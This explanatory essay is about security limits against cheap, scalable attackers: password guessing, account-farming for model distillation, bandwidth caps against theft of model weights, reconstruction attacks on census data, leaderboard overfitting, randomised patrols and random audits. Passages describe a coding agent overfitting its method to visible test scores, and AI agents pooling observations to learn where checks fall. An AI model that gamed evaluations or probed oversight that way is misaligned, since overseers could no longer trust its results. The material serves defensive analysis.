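The cleanest remedy for guessing attacks is a secret too large to guess. NIST requires limits on failed attempts for one-time codes shorter than 64 bits. A program making a million guesses a second would need more than half a million years to try every 64-bit secret. People can't remember random secrets of that size, so NIST asks for at least 15 characters when a password is the only protection. A password manager makes this easy, but people who choose their own 15 characters often choose predictable ones.

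Passkeys replace the password a user chooses with a cryptographic key held on the user's device. The site sends the device a fresh random challenge, and the device answers with a signature that only that key can produce. NIST requires the key to have a strength of at least 112 bits. Spreading guesses over a million accounts makes an attacker a million times more likely to find a key, but even at a trillion guesses a second the search would take more than 100 million years. A short PIN or a fingerprint may unlock the key, but an attacker needs the device in hand to try guesses. NIST similarly recommends checking fingerprints on the device rather than on a central server, because an attack on a central server can reach many more people.

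Passkeys cause trouble for honest users who lose their device. Many services let people copy passkeys between devices through a cloud account, which then needs protection too. If a site restores access by sending a six-digit code, attackers will try to guess the code, and the site will need a lockout again. Passkeys also don't stop people from opening thousands of accounts of their own.

Charging for identities helps with that, but less than it may seem. At $20 each, the 25,000 accounts in the Alibaba case would have cost $500,000, which is little to a company developing a leading AI model. A charge of $1,000 would raise the total to $25 million, but it would also drive away most ordinary customers. Verifying identity separates customers from copiers better, because an honest person has to prove who they are only once, while a copier has to find 25,000 people. However, it also excludes people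 without the right documents, ends anonymous use, and creates a store of personal records that could be stolen. Anthropic has so far strengthened its checks on the types of account that fraudsters used most, which are those for education, security research and start-ups.

A cheaper approach is to apply one limit to all the accounts that share something harder to multiply than an account, such as a device or payment card. In early November 2026 OpenAI began to restrict how many paid accounts could share one device or card, according to *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Families and small offices also share devices and cards. NIST tells public-facing services to let several people register the same device, though they may set a maximum to prevent large-scale fraud. The 机器之心 report also collected complaints from people who said OpenAI had banned them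 although they used their accounts only for themselves. OpenAI had not commented, so the complaints are hard to assess, but any rule that bans accounts for their links to other accounts will ban some innocent users.

A service can limit an attacker's overall chance of success by capping wrong guesses across all accounts. If a site allows 10,000 wrong six-digit codes a day in total, an attacker's chance of opening any account that day is at most about 1%, however many accounts or addresses the guesses involve. But if the site has a million users and one in a hundred mistypes a code each day, honest mistakes alone use up the allowance. An attacker making 100 guesses a second can use it up in two minutes, and then nobody can log in. The cap reduces the risk of break-ins but increases the risk of outages, which may be acceptable for a weapons store but not for a hospital. Query budgets similarly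 cap the total information a database reveals across all questions, whoever asks them.

A limit can also apply to how much data leaves a system. A model's weights are the numbers that training has set, and anyone who has them can run the model without its owner's permission. If the weights take up 1 terabyte and no more than 10 gigabytes a day can leave the system that holds them, copying them out takes at least 100 days. An intruder who breaks in a thousand times in one day can still copy only 10 gigabytes that day. When Anthropic adopted stricter security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth for this reason, noting that the size of the weights helps the defender.

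The value of a 100-day delay depends on somebody watching for the leak. If the defenders have a 5% chance of noticing it on any given day, they have a 99.4% chance of noticing it within 100 days. An intruder who stores each number less precisely, compressing the weights to a quarter of their size, needs only 25 days, and the chance of discovery drops to 72%. The limit also has to apply to the total across all routes out, and it has to be enforced by equipment that an intruder on the servers can't reconfigure. Otherwise the intruder can open more connections, much as a copier opens more accounts.

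This control also inconveniences staff. Engineers who want to move the weights to another data centre face the same 100 days, so they need an exception, and an intruder will look for a way to use it. Answers to customers have to get out too. A thousand words of plain text take up about 6 kilobytes, so 10 gigabytes a day is enough for about 1.7 million answers of that length, far fewer than a large provider sends. The provider therefore has to meter answers separately and check that nobody is hiding pieces of the weights in them. Even then, the cap doesn't protect against distillation. At a thousand words each, the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February account would come to about 96 gigabytes, less than a tenth of the terabyte, and all of it would have left as ordinary answers to customers.

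## Query limits on confidential databases and test sets

Hospitals, tax offices and census bureaus hold records that they must keep secret, but researchers need totals and averages from them. A statistical database is meant to satisfy both needs by answering questions only about groups. The traditional safeguard was to refuse any question that covered fewer than a minimum number of people.

*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) shows how little a minimum group size protects individual records. Its example is a college with twelve employees and a minimum group size of two. The system also refuses groups of more than ten, because otherwise anyone could subtract the total for eleven people from the total for all twelve. Suppose someone wants to know the salary of Dodd, the only woman who is a computer science professor. The system will give the total salary of the five women, $90,000,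 and the total for the four women who are not computer science professors, $75,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

Raising the minimum group size doesn't help much, because the questioner can pad the group with other people. The total for all the men plus Dodd is $119,000, and the total for all the women, including Dodd, is $90,000. Together these count Dodd twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the whole payroll of $194,000 again leaves Dodd's salary of $15,000. Denning and colleagues call the padding group a tracker, and the same tracker can expose anyone in the database. Even with a minimum of four people out of twelve, a version with two padding groups revealed how much Dodd had given to political campaigns. Under a much stricter rule, the system could answer hardly any questions.

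Finding a tracker takes little effort. In one medical database, ten or fewer characteristics singled out 98 of 100 randomly chosen patients. Someone who knows ten such facts about a patient can find a tracker within 1,024 questions. That would take a person 17 hours at one question a minute, and a program less than six minutes at three questions a second. A random guess at a tracker often works too. The rule worked only if nobody asked two questions and subtracted one answer from the other, and doing so took little attention even in 1979.

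A system could log every question and refuse any that would reveal one person's data when combined with earlier answers. But two people can each ask for one total and combine the answers, so the system would have to treat all users as one. Per-account limits fail here, as they do against password guessing, because the attempts can be spread across accounts.

### Rebuilding a database from approximate answers

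Another response is to make every answer slightly wrong. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that slight errors are not enough to protect the data. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the proof plainly.

Suppose a database holds one secret about each of n people, such as whether they have a certain disease, and the attacker already knows everything else about them. The attacker asks how many people in a given group have the disease, and each answer may be wrong by up to 5% of n. The attack has three steps:

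1. Ask about every possible group. There are 2^n of them.
2. Search for a list of guesses, one per person, that agrees with every answer to within 5% of n. At least one such list exists, because the truth is one.
3. Accept any list that passes.

An accepted list is wrong about at most 20% of the n people. If it were wrong about more, it would mark more than 0.1n healthy people as ill or more than 0.1n ill people as healthy. The list's count of ill people in that group would differ from the true count by more than 0.1n, so no answer could be within 0.05n of both. The attacker asked about that group, so the answer would have ruled the list out.

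With 100 people, this attack needs about 10^30 questions, too many for any computer. The 2003 paper's other attack is practical. The attacker asks about random groups, whose number is roughly proportional to n, and uses linear programming, a fast, standard optimisation method, to find guesses that fit the answers. This works if the errors in the answers are well below the square root of n. For a database of a million people, that means errors well below 1,000, or 0.1% of the database. Statisticians routinely accept larger errors when they survey a sample instead of everybody.

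Cohen and colleagues quote a textbook's summary that "overly accurate answers to too many questions" will destroy privacy. Some of them carried out reconstruction attacks on Diffix, a commercial system designed to prevent reconstruction with less noise than the theory calls for. They warn that a system can block reconstruction without protecting privacy. For example, if a database published the full records of a random half of its members, no one could rebuild the other half, but everyone in the published half would be exposed.

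### The 2010 US census

The US Census Bureau tried reconstruction on its own data. For the 2010 census, it had swapped some households' records between locations and then published more than 150 billion statistics, many of them for single city blocks, about 308.7 million people. It released individual records only as a 10% sample, and that sample identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people. The rules for tables were looser because the bureau, like other statistical agencies, assumed that combining people's records into totals hid the individuals.

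*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) begins with a block in Yankton, South Dakota, that had one resident. Anyone who reads three tables can learn that he was a non-Hispanic white man aged 25 to 29. For larger blocks, the team treated each published number as an equation and used commercial software to find a set of records that satisfied all of them. They used 34 of the 180 sets of tables. In 70% of inhabited blocks, with 97 million residents, only one set of records fitted. In those blocks, an attacker can be certain of having the exact records behind the tables, including each person's sex, age band, race and ethnicity, without seeing any confidential data. Leaving out two of the 34 table sets reduced the number of residents to 83 million, so those two sets exposed another 14 million people, although each table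 had looked harmless.

These records have no names, so the team matched them to files that list people's names, addresses, sex and birth dates. It then checked the race and ethnicity it had inferred against the real census answers. With commercial files from around 2010, the inferences were correct for 68 million of 166 million people, or 41%. With an ideal file, with details taken from the census itself, they were correct for 78% of 268 million.

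Critics objected that guessing does just as well, and overall it does. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block was right 46% of the time with the commercial files and 77% with the ideal file. Abowd and colleagues accept this but argue that the overall rate is the wrong measure, because a breach of confidentiality is an inference that would have been impossible without the person's own answers. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, for example, 96.7% of people identified as white, so anyone can guess a resident's race with confidence whether or not that resident answered the census.

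The team therefore looked at blocks with only one possible reconstruction, and within them at people who differed from the block's majority and were the only person there of their sex and age band. With the ideal file, the attack inferred race and ethnicity for 2.4 million such people and was correct for 2.3 million, or 95%. Guessing the most common value was correct for 2.5%, and guessing in proportion to the block's population was correct for 20%. The commercial files covered fewer of these people, but the attack was still correct for 560,000 of 587,000.

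In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) responds to earlier results by objecting that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each would attach different identities to the records. This objection has some force for exact ages, since only 47% of the reconstructed records matched a real one on every field, including exact age, compared with 92% with age bands. But with age bands, Abowd and colleagues calculate that no alternative reconstruction could differ in more than 20.1% of records, and that no alternative exists for the 97 million people.

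The critics seem right that the headline totals are weak evidence of harm. The evidence is much stronger for people who differ from their neighbours, whom the swapping was supposed to protect. Race may not be especially sensitive information to reveal to someone who already knows a person's name and address. The published tables also cover household relationships, which could reveal a same-sex marriage or an adopted child, but the team did not try to reconstruct those relationships.

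### A budget for all questioners together

Dinur and Nissim's result led within a few years to differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and others introduced in 2006. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, insist that a definition of privacy must state the adversary's power and what the adversary already knows from other sources. Differential privacy sets no limit on either, and requires that the published answers be almost equally likely with or without any one person's record.

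Let M be the procedure, partly random, that turns a database into answers. M has a privacy loss of at most e if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) is in S] ≤ exp(e) × P[M(D′) is in S]

where exp is the exponential function. If e is 0.1, one person's record can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely.

The usual way to achieve this for a count is to add random noise x with a probability density proportional to exp(−e|x|). One person can change the true count by at most 1, which shifts the curve of possible answers by at most 1 and changes its height at any point by a factor of at most exp(e). With e = 0.1, the noise averages 10 in size and stays within 30 about 95% of the time, which hardly matters for a count of 100,000. For a total, the noise must be large enough to hide the largest amount that one person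 could contribute. If no salary at Dodd's college could exceed $25,000, the noise would average $250,000, more than the entire payroll, so a database of twelve people can't give useful answers safely.

Someone who asks for the same count 100 times can average the answers, which reduces the error from about 10 to about 1. Under the composition rule, each answer with fresh noise multiplies the possible change in probability by at most exp(e), so k answers multiply it by at most exp(ke), and the total loss is at most ke. At e = 0.1, the total loss from 100 answers can reach 10. This allows probabilities to change by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000, so the guarantee offers almost no protection.

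A more careful calculation gives a better bound. An answer sometimes points towards a person's presence in the database and sometimes away from it, so the losses partly cancel. Except with a small probability d, the total loss is at most

e × √(2k ln(1/d)) + ke × (exp(e) − 1)

When e is small, the advanced bound grows roughly with the square root of k. For 10,000 answers at e = 0.001 each, with d set at one in a million, the simple rule gives a total of 10 and the advanced bound gives 0.54. At 0.54, one person's record can make an outcome at most 1.7 times as likely. The noise in each count averages 1,000, which is tolerable for a country of ten million people but makes the counts useless for a town of 5,000.

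This calculation does not depend on who asks the questions. Ten thousand people who ask one question each and pool the answers learn no more than one person who asks all 10,000, even if they choose each question after seeing the previous answers. The database's operator can therefore set the query budget as a maximum total loss, and the guarantee holds for any number of accounts. Unlike the minimum-size rule, this budget does not rely on the assumption that few people will combine answers, because the database enforces the limit on total loss.

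Once the budget runs out, the database has to stop answering. Adding more noise to each answer delays this, but no design can avoid both the noise and the limit, because Dinur and Nissim's attack works on any system that gives too many accurate answers. As with a site-wide cap on wrong guesses, one program can also use up the shared budget and leave nothing for honest researchers. The bureau avoided this for the 2020 census by adding its noise in advance to produce one set of protected records, then calculating the tables from those. Anyone can analyse the protected output without limit, because further calculation on it reveals nothing new about the original records.

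When the bureau applied its 2020 system to the 2010 data, the attack was right about only 22% of the most exposed people, roughly the same as guessing in proportion to the block's population. If the bureau had instead swapped half of all households, the attack would have been right 78% of the time. The 2020 system also made the data less accurate in small places. In blocks with fewer than ten people, the share of reconstructed records that matched real ones fell from 74% to 8%. Abowd and colleagues maintain that the data were still accurate enough for drawing voting districts.

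The US government has since rejected this trade. In June 2026, the Commerce Department banned "noise infusion" from all statistics published by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* reproduces the order, which favors "coarsening" (publishing less detailed categories) and permits withholding figures only as a last resort. That leaves the Census Bureau with fewer or vaguer answers. In August, its officials conceded that they would be unable to publish some data they had released before, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026). One official said that small groups were the hardest to protect and that privacy methods had hurt them the most. Both points follow mathematically, because noise large enough to hide one person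 also obscures a group of ten.

### Test sets that wear out

Developers of AI models and other prediction software measure their work on a test set, a collection of examples whose correct answers they don't see. Each time they submit a model, they learn its score. This makes the test set a confidential database too, and every score is an answer to a question about it. A developer may learn enough from the scores to do well on these particular examples without having a better model.

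Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 sets of random answers. About half will score slightly above 50%. The attacker keeps those, reverses every answer in the others, and takes the majority answer to each question across all 1,000 sets. The combined answers score about 60% on this test and 50% on any new one. With 10,000 submissions, they score about 79% on the original test. A person making ten submissions a day would need more than three months to make 1,000, while a program with no cap on submissions could finish in minutes.

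*The Ladder* (2015), by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, shows that the error of an ordinary competition leaderboard can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. If participants had to fix all their submissions before seeing any scores, the error would grow only with the square root of the logarithm of that number. The difference arises because participants can adapt each submission to earlier scores.

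Differential privacy helps here because an analysis that barely depends on any one example can't closely fit the whole test set. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) began research on this idea. Dwork and colleagues then used it to build a reusable holdout in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). A holdout is a test set kept aside to check conclusions. The analyst can use the training data freely but can reach the holdout only through a program that compares a result on the two sets. If the two results roughly agree, the program confirms the training result. If they disagree, it returns the holdout result with some noise and deducts from a budget. An analyst therefore uses up the budget mainly by overfitting, or finding patterns that exist only in the training data.

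The number of bad hypotheses that a reusable holdout can handle is still limited, and according to *The Generic Holdout* (2018) it grows only with the square of the holdout's size. Hardt, Jonathan Ullman and Thomas Steinke proved in 2014 and 2015 that this is close to a general limit. Under a standard assumption of cryptography, no efficient program with n examples can accurately answer many more than n^2 adaptive questions about averages. Ignoring constants, that is 100 million questions for 10,000 examples. No research group would ask that many by hand, but a program asking 1,000 a second would ask them all in about 28 hours.

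Blum and Hardt avoid this limit by answering a narrower question. Their leaderboard, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Participants therefore learn almost nothing from submitting random changes. The error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, so going from a thousand submissions to a million makes little difference. On data from a real competition, the Ladder's ranking was very close to the ordinary leaderboard's, so honest entrants would have lost little.

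However, the Ladder keeps a separate record for each participant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one person holds M accounts, the organiser needs about M times as much test data for the same accuracy. The 25,000 accounts in the Alibaba case would require about 25,000 times as much. The organiser could instead keep a single record and announce only improvements on the overall best score, but then nobody below first place would learn their score.

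Despite these results, years of reuse did surprisingly little damage to the best-known tests. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), a paper on AI agents that do machine-learning research, reviews the evidence. When Recht and colleagues collected new test sets for image benchmarks, models scored lower on them, but models that did better on the old tests mostly did better on the new ones too. The lower scores probably came from something other than reuse, such as slightly harder images.

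One explanation is that a successful method usually contains little information about the test. If a method fits into 100 bits, there are at most 2^100 such methods, and a test of 50,000 examples can measure all of them to within about 2.7 percentage points with 95% confidence, no matter how many attempts the developer made. The random-voting attack is different because its final answers store a little information from each of 1,000 scores. This suggests that automated search is most dangerous when the test is small, the scores are precise, and the result can be complicated.

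An experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026) had all three features. The researchers wanted to estimate an AI model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from its results on only 32 of them. They asked a coding agent to find the best way to choose the 32 tasks and calculate the estimate. The agent had the results of six models and, after each attempt, saw how far its estimates were from those models' true scores. Over 34 candidate methods, that error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error went from 3.90 points to 4.00. Only this test showed that the improvement on the first six models did not carry over to a new one.

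One held-out model is weak evidence about the size of the effect, and six models are a very small test set. A person might also have overfitted to them, though probably less completely, and would have taken longer. The researchers could have shown the agent rounded scores, or reported only clear improvements as the Ladder does, but with less feedback, an agent also takes longer to find a method that really works. They could also have used more models, but they would have had to pay to run each one on all 107 tasks. The seventh model remains a fair test only as long as nobody uses its results to choose the next method.

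## Randomised airport patrols and attackers who watch them

A patrol schedule can become less effective with repeated use, much as a test set can. Los Angeles International Airport (LAX) had too few police to check cars on every road into the airport at all hours. The police used to alternate their checkpoints between roads, and an attacker could have learned the routine. In August 2007 they began using ARMOR, a program that chooses the roads at random, and that November they extended it to dog patrols in the terminals.

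*Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes how ARMOR gives each possible arrangement of checkpoints its own probability. It does this because people are bad at choosing randomly, and a schedule that treats every road alike wastes effort on the unimportant ones. Suppose there are two checkpoints and three roads, and road C matters much less than A or B. ARMOR might choose A and B on 70% of days, A and C on 15%, and B and C on 15%. A target's coverage probability is the chance that the defender is guarding it at a given time. Here it is 85% for A and B, and 30% for C.

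ARMOR finds these probabilities by solving a Stackelberg security game, in which the defender moves first by committing to a random schedule. The attacker watches until they know every coverage probability, then strikes the target with the highest expected gain, without knowing where the guards are that day. The defender chooses the schedule that gives the best result after the attacker responds.

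Police made several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, typically of people bringing weapons to the airport by car. Pita and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment. The model scored three dog teams placed by ARMOR higher than six placed uniformly at random, but that result depends on the model's assumptions about what attackers want.

### Watching for a few days

Real attackers can watch patrols for only a limited time. In *Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, An, Kempe and colleagues (2012) imagine someone who drives round the entrances to LAX on 20 days, then attacks a week later. Their attacker starts with a belief about the patrol schedule, updates it after each observation, and attacks whichever target then looks best. The defender knows the starting belief and the number of observations, and plans the schedule around them.

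The tests used random games with five targets, one guard and payoffs between −100 and 100. The tailored plan beat the plan that assumed an all-seeing attacker by an average of 49.3 points when the attacker made one observation, and by 26.2 when the attacker made ten. It also did significantly better on real data from the LAX dog patrols.

These gains depend heavily on what the attacker believes at the start. In the standard set-up, the attacker starts out believing that the guard covers all targets equally, as firmly as if 55 observations supported it. Ten more observations hardly change this belief, so the defender can exploit the mistake. The defender's advantage was smaller when the attacker began by working out what a sensible defender would do.

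Watching more doesn't always help the attacker. An and colleagues give an example with one guard and two targets, worth 1 and 0.99. The defender loses a target's value if it is attacked while unguarded, and nothing if it is guarded. The plan that assumes an all-seeing attacker guards the more valuable target on 50.25% of days and the other on 49.75%, so the expected loss is 0.497 whichever target is attacked.

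An attacker who has no firm belief at the start and watches for one day will attack whichever target they saw unguarded, and the defender still can't get the expected loss below 0.497. After two days, the attacker may have seen each target guarded once. Both then look equally well guarded, so the attacker picks the one worth 1. By guarding that target on about 61% of days, the defender can reduce the expected loss to 0.469, which is lower than when the attacker watches for only one day.

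An and colleagues warn that such a plan "could backfire seriously" if the estimate of how long the attacker watches is slightly wrong. In the same example, the 61% plan has an expected loss of 0.52 if the attacker watches for only one day. If the attacker watches for months, they learn that the other target has a guard on only 39% of days, and the expected loss rises to 0.60. The all-seeing plan has an expected loss of 0.497 in both cases.

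In the random games, too, underestimating how much the attacker watched was worse than overestimating it. A defender who planned for one observation when the attacker made ten did 41.0 points worse than with the right estimate. A defender who made the opposite mistake did 21.3 points worse. When the attacker made ten observations, a defender who had planned for three or fewer would have done better with the plan that assumes an all-seeing attacker.

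An attacker may also decide when to stop watching. In *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution* (An, Brown and colleagues, 2013), each observation lowers the attacker's payoff by an amount c, and the attacker keeps watching only while another observation seems worthwhile. The number of observations can't exceed roughly M/c, where M is the most that an attacker can gain by finding a target unguarded instead of guarded. If M is 20, c is 0.4 and the defender has five possible patrols, an attacker with no firm starting belief makes at most 45 observations. If c falls to 0.004, the maximum is 4,995. The attacker may stop well before the maximum. As c approaches zero, the defender's best plan approaches the best plan against an all-seeing attacker.

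The limit on observations is therefore a limit on the attacker's attention. A person has to spend hours driving round the airport, and police may notice, while using a program that reads roadside cameras avoids almost all of that time and risk.

### What the all-seeing plan can lose

Planning for an all-seeing attacker is wasteful if the real one sees little. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, calculated how wasteful it can be in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Let m be the number of patrols or other resources, d the largest number of targets that one of them can guard at once, and k the number of observations. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the all-seeing plan falls short of the best plan for that particular attacker by at most about

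√(ln(mdk)/k)

Only the mdk + 1 most valuable targets matter, however many there are in total. In k observations the attacker can see guards at no more than mdk different targets, so at least one of these mdk + 1 targets will never have been seen guarded, and the attacker will prefer it to anything less valuable. As k grows, the attacker's estimates of the targets' coverage become accurate, and a plan designed to exploit the attacker's ignorance has little left to gain.

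With the constants from the proof, the bound is 2√(ln(mdk + 1)/k) + 2/(mdk + 1). For ten patrols that each guard one target, it is 1.04 after 20 observations, about half the range of payoffs. It falls to 0.19 after 1,000 observations and 0.02 after 100,000. The true loss may be much smaller, but the theorem gives little information about a person who watches for three weeks and far more about a program that watches all year.

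Blum and colleagues show that the loss can be very large when k is small, using a construction that works for any k. For k = 3, suppose there are 1,000 equally valuable targets and the defender can guard ten at a time.

1. The defender picks 20 of the targets and draws up six patrol plans. There are exactly 20 ways to choose three plans out of six, so each target gets a different set of three.
2. Each plan guards every target whose set includes it, which makes ten targets per plan.
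3. Every day the defender picks one of the six plans at random. Each of the 20 targets is in three of the six plans, so its coverage probability is 50%.

After three observations, the attacker has seen at most three of the plans. At least three remain unseen, and one of the 20 targets is guarded only in unseen plans. As far as the attacker knows, nobody ever guards it, so they attack it, and half the time they find a guard there.

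The attacker has never seen a guard at the other 980 targets either. Blum and colleagues assume that an attacker who sees no difference between targets attacks the one listed first, and the defender has put the 20 at the top of the list. Making those 20 very slightly more valuable would have the same effect.

An attacker who watches for longer sees guards at all 20 targets and strikes one of the 980 that never have them. This takes four different plans, and the chance of having seen that many is 28% after four observations and 98% after ten. Spreading the guards evenly would protect each of the 1,000 targets only 1% of the time, so the 50% protection came wholly from the attacker's ignorance. After ten observations, guarding only the 20 stops an attack about 0.9% of the time, slightly less often than even coverage does.

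The defender can't keep up by redesigning the plans for a larger k, because achieving the same result against ten observations would require 184,756 targets, with half of them guarded at any time.

### Attackers that observe cheaply

The theorem holds whether the observer is a person, an AI agent that notes which of its actions lead to a check, or a program that probes a filter with random settings. If 500 copies of an agent make 20 observations each and share their notes, k is 10,000. In a zero-sum game, the all-seeing plan guarantees the defender the same minimum result at any k, because an attacker who already knows every probability has nothing more to learn from past schedules.

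An and colleagues also assume that an attack is too complicated for anyone to see the day's checkpoints and immediately strike somewhere else. Even the plan designed for an all-seeing attacker relies on this second limit on attention. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) points out that the deployed systems all assumed that attackers could not see even part of the day's deployment.

*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an example with two routes and one perfect sensor. If the defender places the sensor at random, it catches an intruder who knows only the probabilities and takes one route half the time. An intruder who can see where the sensor is today takes the other route and is never caught. A person with a carload of equipment may struggle to change plans at the last minute, but software can choose its route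 after looking. Against such software, the defender has to guard both routes or hide the day's choice until the attacker has committed to a target, as with an audit draw.

The reassuring theorem also fails when the game is not zero-sum. The LAX game is not zero-sum, because even an attacker whom the police catch may gain from the publicity. Blum and colleagues give an example that can be pictured as one guard protecting two warehouses, one full and one nearly empty. The attacker values them equally and gains only by finding one unguarded. The defender gains 1 by catching the attacker at the nearly empty warehouse and loses 1 if an attack on the full one succeeds. Every other outcome is worth 0 to the defender, who therefore prefers an attack on the nearly empty warehouse.

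The plan designed for an all-seeing attacker guards each warehouse half the time, which leaves the attacker indifferent between them. The standard theory assumes that an indifferent attacker chooses the target that suits the defender, which gives the defender an average of 0.5. But an attacker who makes an odd number of observations will, by chance, have seen one warehouse guarded more often, and will attack the other. Half the time that is the full one, so the defender's average falls to zero for any odd number of observations.

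The defender can fix this by guarding the empty warehouse slightly less, say on 45% of days. After about 270 observations, the attacker has a 95% chance of noticing the difference and choosing the empty warehouse. The defender then averages about 0.4, so in this case careful observation by the attacker helps the defender.

This fragility is common. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, proved that in almost all games where the best commitment is random, the attacker has another response that is equally good for them but worse for the defender. Zero-sum games are an exception. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, showed that a tiny error in what the attacker observes can spoil such a commitment. Their remedy is to shift it slightly away from the point where the attacker is indifferent, as in the warehouse example. The more the attacker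 observes, the smaller the shift can be, so the problem is smaller when the attacker can easily observe the defender.

LAX also has some protection if attackers can't watch its patrols. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) proved that when each unit guards a single target and the attacker strikes only once, the plan designed for an all-seeing attacker is also a sound choice against one who can't watch but reasons well about the defender. The result often fails if the attacker can strike several targets at once. Guards who would barely reduce the damage at a sensitive site may be useful there mainly because an attacker sees them and goes elsewhere. If nobody is watching, they would do more good at another target that the attacker is also going to hit. Automation makes simultaneous attacks easier, so this exception probably matters more now than in 2011.

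For most defenders, planning for an attacker who watches indefinitely still seems the sound default. It suits cases where the two sides' interests are roughly opposed, the day's choice stays hidden, and nobody can reliably say the most an attacker might watch. A tailored plan makes sense only if the defender has good evidence that the attacker sees little and could tolerate being wrong. The default can look much weaker because it doesn't count the attacker's ignorance as protection. In the example with 1,000 targets, it offers 1% protection where the tailored plan seemed to offer 50%. To guard every target half the time against an attacker who watches indefinitely, the defender would have to cover 500 targets a day instead of ten.

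## Random audits of taxpayers, firms and AI agents

An audit usually happens after a false tax return has been filed, whereas an airport patrol tries to be in the right place during an attack. The audit therefore prevents cheating only if people expect the penalty to outweigh the gain. The economist Gary Becker turned this into a calculation in 1968, and *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI.

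Suppose a violation is worth g, and an auditor who examines it takes back the gain and imposes a penalty F. If the chance of an audit is p, the violator's expected gain is

(1 − p) × g − p × F

This is negative when p is greater than g/(g + F). With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 90, any audit rate above 10% makes cheating unprofitable on average.

Random audits can deter even a violator with unlimited attention, provided that the violator really pays each penalty and can't predict which violations the auditor will examine. At an audit rate of 11%, each violation then loses 1 on average, so a program that commits a million of them should expect to lose a million. Both conditions have held fairly well for people, because starting again under a new name or working out how auditors choose their targets takes a lot of effort. An adversary who works through disposable accounts loses only the price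 of a new one when caught. If that price is 20, the audit rate has to exceed one in three to deter violations.

### The paradox of penalties

Auditors also respond to costs. Suppose an audit costs 3 and catching a violation is worth 20 to the auditor. Auditing wastes money if nobody cheats, but if auditors stop, cheating becomes profitable, and once enough people cheat, auditing is worth the cost again. Game theorists call this an inspection game. In its only equilibrium, both sides act at random, and neither can do better by changing only its own rate of cheating or auditing.

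The equilibrium audit rate p leaves violators indifferent between cheating and complying. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 90, this requires 10 − 100p = 0, so the auditor examines 10% of cases. The equilibrium violation rate q leaves the auditor indifferent between auditing and not auditing, so 20q = 3 and q is 15%.

If the government raises the penalty to 190, violators are indifferent when 10 − 200p = 0, and the audit rate falls to 5%. The violation rate stays at 15% because it depends only on the auditor's costs and rewards. This lack of effect on violations is known as the paradox of penalties. In this model, violations fall only if audits become cheaper or catches become more valuable to the auditor. Software that cut the cost of an audit from 3 to 1 would lower the violation rate to 5%.

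The paradox disappears if the auditor can commit to a rate in advance, as the airport police did with their patrols. An agency that always audits 11% of cases deters everyone in the example, and a heavier penalty then lets it audit less without weakening deterrence. This commitment is hard to keep because a budget committee will eventually ask why it is paying for audits that find nothing. *Dynamic Monitoring* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) identifies a reason to keep auditing: audits produce data that help the inspector in future, and wanting that data keeps the inspector vigilant, which lowers the violation rate. Software also helps because it can keep selecting cases at random at the same rate after a thousand clean audits, although whoever pays for the audits can still lower the rate.

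### Secret scores for tax returns

Tax offices mostly choose whom to audit by looking for signs of trouble. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gives each return a score that estimates how likely an audit is to change the tax due. The IRS keeps the formula secret and updates it using audits of randomly chosen returns. Scoring directs auditors' time to where it recovers the most money, but the score uses figures the taxpayer supplied, so anyone who knew the formula could adjust a return before filing until it looked safe.

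An ordinary taxpayer learns very little about the formula, because they file one return a year and face at most one audit of it. A firm that prepares 10,000 returns a year can learn much more. Suppose it describes a doubtful deduction one way on half the returns and another way on the rest, and the IRS audits 1% of the first group and 0.5% of the second. The firm then sees about 50 audits in the first group and 25 in the second, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. People could always have run this experiment, but software makes it easy to run hundreds and track the results.

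Erik Hemberg, Una-May O'Reilly and colleagues at MIT automated the search for tax schemes in *Detecting Tax Evasion* (2016). Their program represents a scheme as a series of transactions between partnerships and other entities, calculates the tax due under a simplified version of US partnership law, and scores the series for audit risk. It keeps the schemes that combine low tax with low risk, varies them, and repeats the process. A second process adjusts the audit scores to catch the schemes that are currently succeeding. The schemes and scores adapted to each other in cycles, with new schemes exploiting whatever the scores gave little weight.

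The researchers meant this as an early warning for tax authorities. Their program had a great advantage over a real evader because it could check the audit score without limit. An evader would have to approximate the IRS formula from past audits, and it is unclear how accurate the approximation could be. Still, a secret formula gives weaker protection than a secret random number used only once, because each return filed can reveal a little about the formula.

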